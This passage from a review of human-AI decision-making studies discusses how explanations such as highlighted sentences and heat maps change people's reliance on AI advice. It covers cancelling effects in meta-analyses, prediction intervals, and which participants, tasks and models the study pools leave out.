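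| | No explanation, either task | Dose, sentence highlighted | Slide, heat map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed, of 60 | 45 | 49 | 51 |
| Wrong advice followed, of 40 | 20 | 16 | 34 |
| Final answers right, of 100 | 65 | 73 | 57 |

The highlighted sentence lets people check the answer, and they get eight more answers right. The heat map makes nearly every answer look convincing, so people now follow 85% of both the right and the wrong advice, and they get eight fewer answers right. With a standard deviation of 10 points, the effects are 0.8 and −0.8, both large, and their average is zero. More studies of both kinds would narrow the confidence interval around zero, so the conclusion that explanations do nothing would look better supported even though it is wrong for each task.

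The confidence interval describes only the average effect. The prediction interval shows how much effects differ, by giving the range in which the true effect of a similar new study is likely to lie. Schemmer and colleagues report a prediction interval of −0.59 to 0.74 for explanations, so a new study could find a clear harm or a clear benefit. The interval is wide partly because it is based on only 11 comparisons.

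Haag's larger pool is evidence that large effects in opposite directions are uncommon. Chance could not explain about half of the variation between its results, but most of that half came from five unusual estimates. Without them, the average was 0.10 and the remaining results were fairly consistent. So most explanations in these experiments probably made little difference to accuracy. That may be because few of them let people verify an answer, which was also rare in the comparisons that Fok and Weld classified. None of these meta-analyses grouped experiments by how easily people could check the answer, so they can't show whether the effect depends on it.

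Effects can also cancel out within a single experiment. Both meta-analyses of explanations measured effects on accuracy, so an explanation that led people to follow a few more right recommendations and the same number of additional wrong ones would count as having no effect.

### Who and what the pools leave out

The studies that measure reliance best include few experts. Twenty of Raees and Papangelis's 22 papers used novices, and seven used a simulated AI. Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 pool contains more experts, and in it human-AI pairs performed worse than the better of the human or the AI alone by the same amount (−0.23) whether or not the participants were experts. In the 2026 pool, however, people recruited from crowdsourcing sites gained less from AI than other participants did. Results from crowdsourced participants may therefore understate how much AI helps professionals, and they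 are weak evidence on whether a pathologist can use a heat map that means nothing to a layperson.

The reviews cover almost no long-term use. Haag excluded studies in which people saw explanations only after finishing a task, because those explanations were meant to improve the next task. This made the remaining experiments easier to compare, but it left out the benefit that many users of the bird app Merlin hoped for, which was learning to do without the AI. In *Effects of Explanations in Human-AI Interaction*, Reinhard, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed 107 experiments on explanations from 2000 to 2025 and named long-term effects as a direction for future research. They also called for new kinds of explanation for generative AI and for agents that carry out tasks on their own.

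The meta-analyses lag behind current models. The 2024 meta-analysis covers studies only up to June 2023, when few such experiments used chatbots. The 2026 meta-analysis covers only generative AI, but it includes only peer-reviewed papers, and the model a paper tests is usually out of date by the time the paper passes review. This lag matters because the relative strength of person and AI was one of the best predictors of the outcome. As models improve, the AI alone outperforms the person alone on more decisions, and in the 2024 meta-analysis, adding a person in such cases lowered the score.

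Groups are missing for a different reason. The meta-analyses of performance mostly compare individuals, and studies of groups are hard to identify by their vocabulary. Shi and colleagues selected 86 of 419 papers on human-AI teaming to read in full. Judging by titles and abstracts, 74 of these looked like core evidence and 12 looked borderline. After a full reading, 36 of the 74 dropped out and 4 of the 12 moved in. The papers they reviewed included both an endoscopist who reviews videos with AI support and an intensive-care team that coordinates with an AI agent.

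The 86 papers were chosen for variety, so the share that dropped out does not apply to the whole field, but it does suggest caution about automated reviews. Shi and colleagues had language models label the same papers in four runs, and even where all four runs agreed, about a third of the labels differed from those based on the full text. Sorting papers by who worked with whom is harder than picking out experiments with generative AI, which is what the agents did for the 2026 pool, but anyone who wants to combine studies of groups will have to do it.
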